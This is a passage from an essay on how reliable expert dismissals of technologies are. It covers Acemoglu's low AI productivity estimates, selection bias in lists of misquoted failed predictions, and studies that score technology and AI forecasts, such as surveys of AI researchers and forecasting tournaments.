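Muehlhauser had also accused the scientists of overconfidence, which in psychology means being right less often than one's stated confidence implies, as when predictions made with 60 percent confidence come true less than 60 percent of the time. A reader asked how he could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that had turned out to be true. The reply in the comments was "You can't", with the qualification that the scientists' two statements could still be incoherent. Muehlhauser accepted that he had made a mistake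 and withdrew the accusation, adding a footnote that he couldn't draw that conclusion without knowing how their other predictions had turned out. He kept the charge of incoherence. The same limit on what anyone can infer from a few bad predictions applies to the personal argument against Krugman.

### Doubts about capability and doubts about the economy

Krugman's doubts are mainly about how much AI's abilities will change the economy, rather than about what AI will be able to do. In a June 2026 conversation with the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, he said that even sceptics had to admit AI was "really impressive". In *The Economics of Technological Change*, Krugman (2026) says he has no special insight into what AI will do.

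In posts collected by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu also granted that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities" and that AI is potentially very important and transformative. But he expects its economic effect to be small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports his estimate as a gain of roughly 0.55 percent in total factor productivity over the next decade. Acemoglu expects companies to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 or 1.5 percent.

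That is close to the 0.66 percent he calculated in 2024 by multiplying four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
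| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than about three times Acemoglu's, but together they give a result ten times as large.

Acemoglu has several reasons for choosing low inputs. In a 2024 essay for Fortune, he ruled out work that involves much contact with the physical world, such as construction, and work that is essentially social, such as psychiatry. He told Lichtenberg that automation raises productivity only when machines are significantly cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out the gain. He also thinks most studies overstate the benefits because they test easy, well-defined tasks.

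AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, have not changed Acemoglu's mind. O'Donnell (2026), in *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims*, reports his example of an X-ray technician, who does 30 different tasks, from taking patients' histories to organising archives of mammograms. Acemoglu doubts that agents can switch between these tasks as easily as a person does. He adds that nobody has yet built AI applications that ordinary workers can use as readily as Word or PowerPoint.

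He also told O'Donnell that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty". By Muehlhauser's test, someone that uncertain can offer 0.55 percent as a best guess but can't confidently rule out a true figure several times higher.

Since the estimate concerns the economy, an AI system that proves a theorem or writes a large program doesn't refute it. Moll and Imas, for example, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. This is partly because people will keep spending on things AI can't fully produce, and because messy jobs and scarce physical inputs will hold back the rest. The baseline they consider more reasonable, 4 or 5 percent a year, is still far above Acemoglu's. At 4.7 percent, an economy doubles in 15 years. Hanson had complained of the same gap between technology and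 economics in July 2000, when he wrote to the mailing list that economists could be faulted for not understanding specific technologies, but that he thought futurists' ignorance of economics was the greater sin.

The two kinds of doubt overlap, though. More capable AI would raise the share of tasks exposed to it and the share worth automating, which are two of the four numbers in Acemoglu's formula. He told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and that he doubts AGI is near. That part of his case is about capability, so progress in AI can undermine it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly growth could depend on AI's capabilities. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its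 extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent.

The productivity statistics don't yet settle the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Acemoglu would expect this, but so would McArdle if the gains are going to come late.

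## How often are experts wrong when they dismiss a technology?

A list of quotations from experts who wrongly dismissed a technology can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, of which 100 succeed, and experts dismiss 20 of the successes and 720 of the 900 failures. Of the 740 technologies they dismiss, 20 succeed, or 2.7 percent, compared with 10 percent of all the technologies proposed. The experts' dismissals would be useful to an investor, even though a critic could quote 20 that were wrong.

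Suppose the experts are much worse, and dismiss 90 of the successes and 810 of the failures. Of the 900 technologies they dismiss, 90, or 10 percent, succeed. That is the same rate as for technologies in general, so the investor learns nothing from these experts' dismissals.

| | Better experts | Worse experts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes dismissed, out of 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Failures dismissed, out of 900 | 720 | 810 |
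| Share of dismissed technologies that succeed | 2.7% | 10% |
| Share of the other technologies that succeed | 31% | 10% |

A list of ten failed dismissals doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a technology. Working that out would also require counting the dismissals that proved right, which people rarely repeat. For example, anyone who doubted in 1967 that people would be hibernating for months at a time by 2000 was correct.

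The news site Quartz concludes from a list of famous failed predictions that experts tend to be right about the direction of change but "systematically wrong" about its pace, form, uses and social consequences. That may be true, but the list suffers from selection bias, because predictions chosen for being wrong would suggest this conclusion even if it were false.

### What misquotation adds

Many of the quotations on such lists are also unreliable. In 2005 Kevin Maney, Watson's biographer, checked about half a dozen famous remarks by technology leaders for *USA Today* and found that only one was genuine. The sample was small, and he picked remarks that people in the industry used all the time, so the proportion may differ for less famous ones.

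Repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten websites that quote the Olsen line may all have copied one book, which relied on one man's memory. Retelling also tends to make a claim broader and more absolute. This is probably how five expected orders for one IBM model became a world market for five computers. Such changes make the speaker look more foolish, probably because people prefer to repeat the better story.

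However, exposing the Watson quotation as false removes only one supposed failure from the list. It doesn't show that experts foresaw well, because nobody has counted the hundreds of other dismissals. Lists of quotations also miss real failures, because a bad forecast inside a company seldom produces a memorable sentence. For example, nobody is quoted on demand for the IBM 650 computer, which IBM underestimated by a factor of about 40.

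### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Some people who make this argument use better sources. In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord says that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, people should doubt the technology but not stake their survival on the scientists being right, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a similar argument in an earlier essay. Both use the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, and Wilbur Wright, as examples.

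Michael Aird agreed with their conclusions but questioned their evidence in *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020). Ord writes that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. But Ord adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed, and that the exact timing is disputed. Aird thought this made the failure less surprising, since the forecast had helped prompt the discovery that proved it wrong.

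Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and he later oversaw the first one. When someone asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist who was there, replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Things with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the odds well even though the reaction happened.

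The only evidence for Wright's 50-year forecast is his own account in a speech seven years later. Aird suggested that Wright might have misremembered or embellished the story, or might have been venting his frustration at the time. Aird also looked up two quotations from a list, cited by Yudkowsky, of people who had called flight impossible. One was well supported, but his quick search for the other found only pages that repeated it without a source.

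Aird's main objection was that the cases were probably unrepresentative. He wrote that people looking for experts' mistakes will find four good examples almost as easily when experts are right 99 percent of the time as when they are right 1 percent of the time.

The writer Gwern replied that every fact Aird had checked was accurate, and that Aird had only speculated about other readings of the Fermi and Wright stories. Gwern also thought the Rutherford case supported Ord, because Rutherford's dismissal prompted the discovery it ruled out, which shows how unpredictable technology is. Aird called this a valid point. Another commenter argued that Fermi's ten percent made little practical difference, since people who hear an expert say "remote" will be just as unprepared whether the expert was wrong or merely unclear.

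Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, made the best defence of hand-picked examples. Nuclear weapons and aeroplanes took almost the whole world by surprise, so if there have been only 100 important technologies, at least 2 percent of them were surprises of this kind. It doesn't matter that these two were hand-picked, because any surprises among the other 98 could only raise the figure.

This works for Kokotajlo's question, which was how often a major technology arrives unexpectedly, but it doesn't show what share of dismissed technologies succeed. In the invented example, someone who checked all 100 successes would find that the better experts had dismissed 20 of them and the worse experts 90. To work out the share, they would also need to know how many of the 900 failures each group had dismissed.

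Ord's claim can hold even if experts are rarely wrong. When the better experts dismiss a technology, it still has a 2.7 percent chance of succeeding, and Rabi would have thought that chance worth worrying about if the technology could kill everyone.

### Studies that score whole sets of forecasts

Researchers can reduce selection bias by scoring every forecast in a book, or every one that meets rules fixed in advance. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright averaged their ratings.

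About 45 percent of the forecasts passed, which is higher than Krugman's count of a third. The rate was about 80 percent in computing and communications, and not much above half in any other field. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated ideas. Albright argues that forecasters did better in computing and communications because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so they could extend a trend they could see.

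Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the book doesn't make clear how far they were trying to predict the future.

A later study of military technology found more accurate forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about handling information again scored higher than those about weapons, vehicles and armour (0.87 compared with 0.65).

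The scoring was fairly lenient. Kott and Perconti removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", and counted a technology as available if anyone in the world was selling it or had a fully tested system, even if no army used it. They also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they call a profound limitation.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was much stricter about dates. It counted a ten-year forecast for 2000 as successful only if it came true between 1997 and 2003. By that standard, 47 of 128 technology forecasts succeeded, or 37 percent. Across all subjects, 48 percent of forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded, compared with 16 percent (10 of 61) of those that relied on expert opinion. Almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

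Mullins found that forecasters overall predicted dates that were too early about as often as too late. The RAND experts seem to be an exception, since the 19 events Mullins could date happened, on average, about six years sooner than they had expected. But that average leaves out the events that never happened, so it makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were.

All three studies deal mainly with forecasts that something would happen, so they measure how often hopeful people are wrong. Kott and Perconti's list includes two forecasts that a technology would not be available on ground or air platforms, one about laser weapons and one about electromagnetic guns, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts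 proved right. Anywhere from none to all of the five errors could have been among the nine negative forecasts, so between 44 and 100 percent of those were right.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides the closest thing to a base rate for dismissals. It compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. This counts equally against the idea that experts' dismissals are especially unreliable and the idea that doubt is the safe choice.

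Wise also found that experts predicted hardly better than anyone else, and that predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Krugman's forecast about the internet's economic impact was a prediction about effects, as are most forecasts about AI and growth.

### Simon, Minsky and the hopeful quotations

One could make an equally embarrassing list of quotations from experts who expected too much of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

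This list has doubtful entries too. Muehlhauser (2016) checked many early forecasts against their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able, within 20 years, to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". He denied saying it when the article appeared, and later called the quotation "made up". The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

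The famous quotations don't represent what most researchers thought, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent, whose view is rarely quoted, thought it would take more than 50.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

A better test uses forecasts that people recorded before they knew the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

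| Result reached by AI | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single result like these could be bad luck, as Fermi's ten percent estimate may have been. The four together look like a real underestimate, although they aren't independent, because the same advances in language models probably produced all four.

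The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, 60 times the actual amount. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

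Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Someone who dismissed every possible change would have scored respectably in this tournament but been badly wrong about AI.

Surveys of AI researchers show a more mixed record. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that the researchers had been too hopeful about six milestones and too cautious about six others. They were exactly right about writing high-school history essays. The milestones they expected too early included folding laundry, which they had predicted by about 2021, and beating the best players of the video game Angry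 Birds.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers' predictions were much less accurate. By 2023, nine milestones had come sooner than they expected. No milestone could have been late by then, because every date they gave was 2024 or later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine within about three months of the survey, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027, so part of their error was not knowing what AI could already do.

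Forecasts for mathematics changed the most between the two surveys. In 2016 the typical researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 the date was 2037. For matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, the date moved from 2051 to 2027. The dates in each pair are at least 24 years apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 12 years or more.

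Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but they have changed a lot. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of predicting such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the survey year did. When Grace's 2016 question was about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*, the median answer was 2138.

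Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet. The panel also records low forecasts for things that never happen, so it could eventually provide a count of correct dismissals, which lists of quotations leave out.
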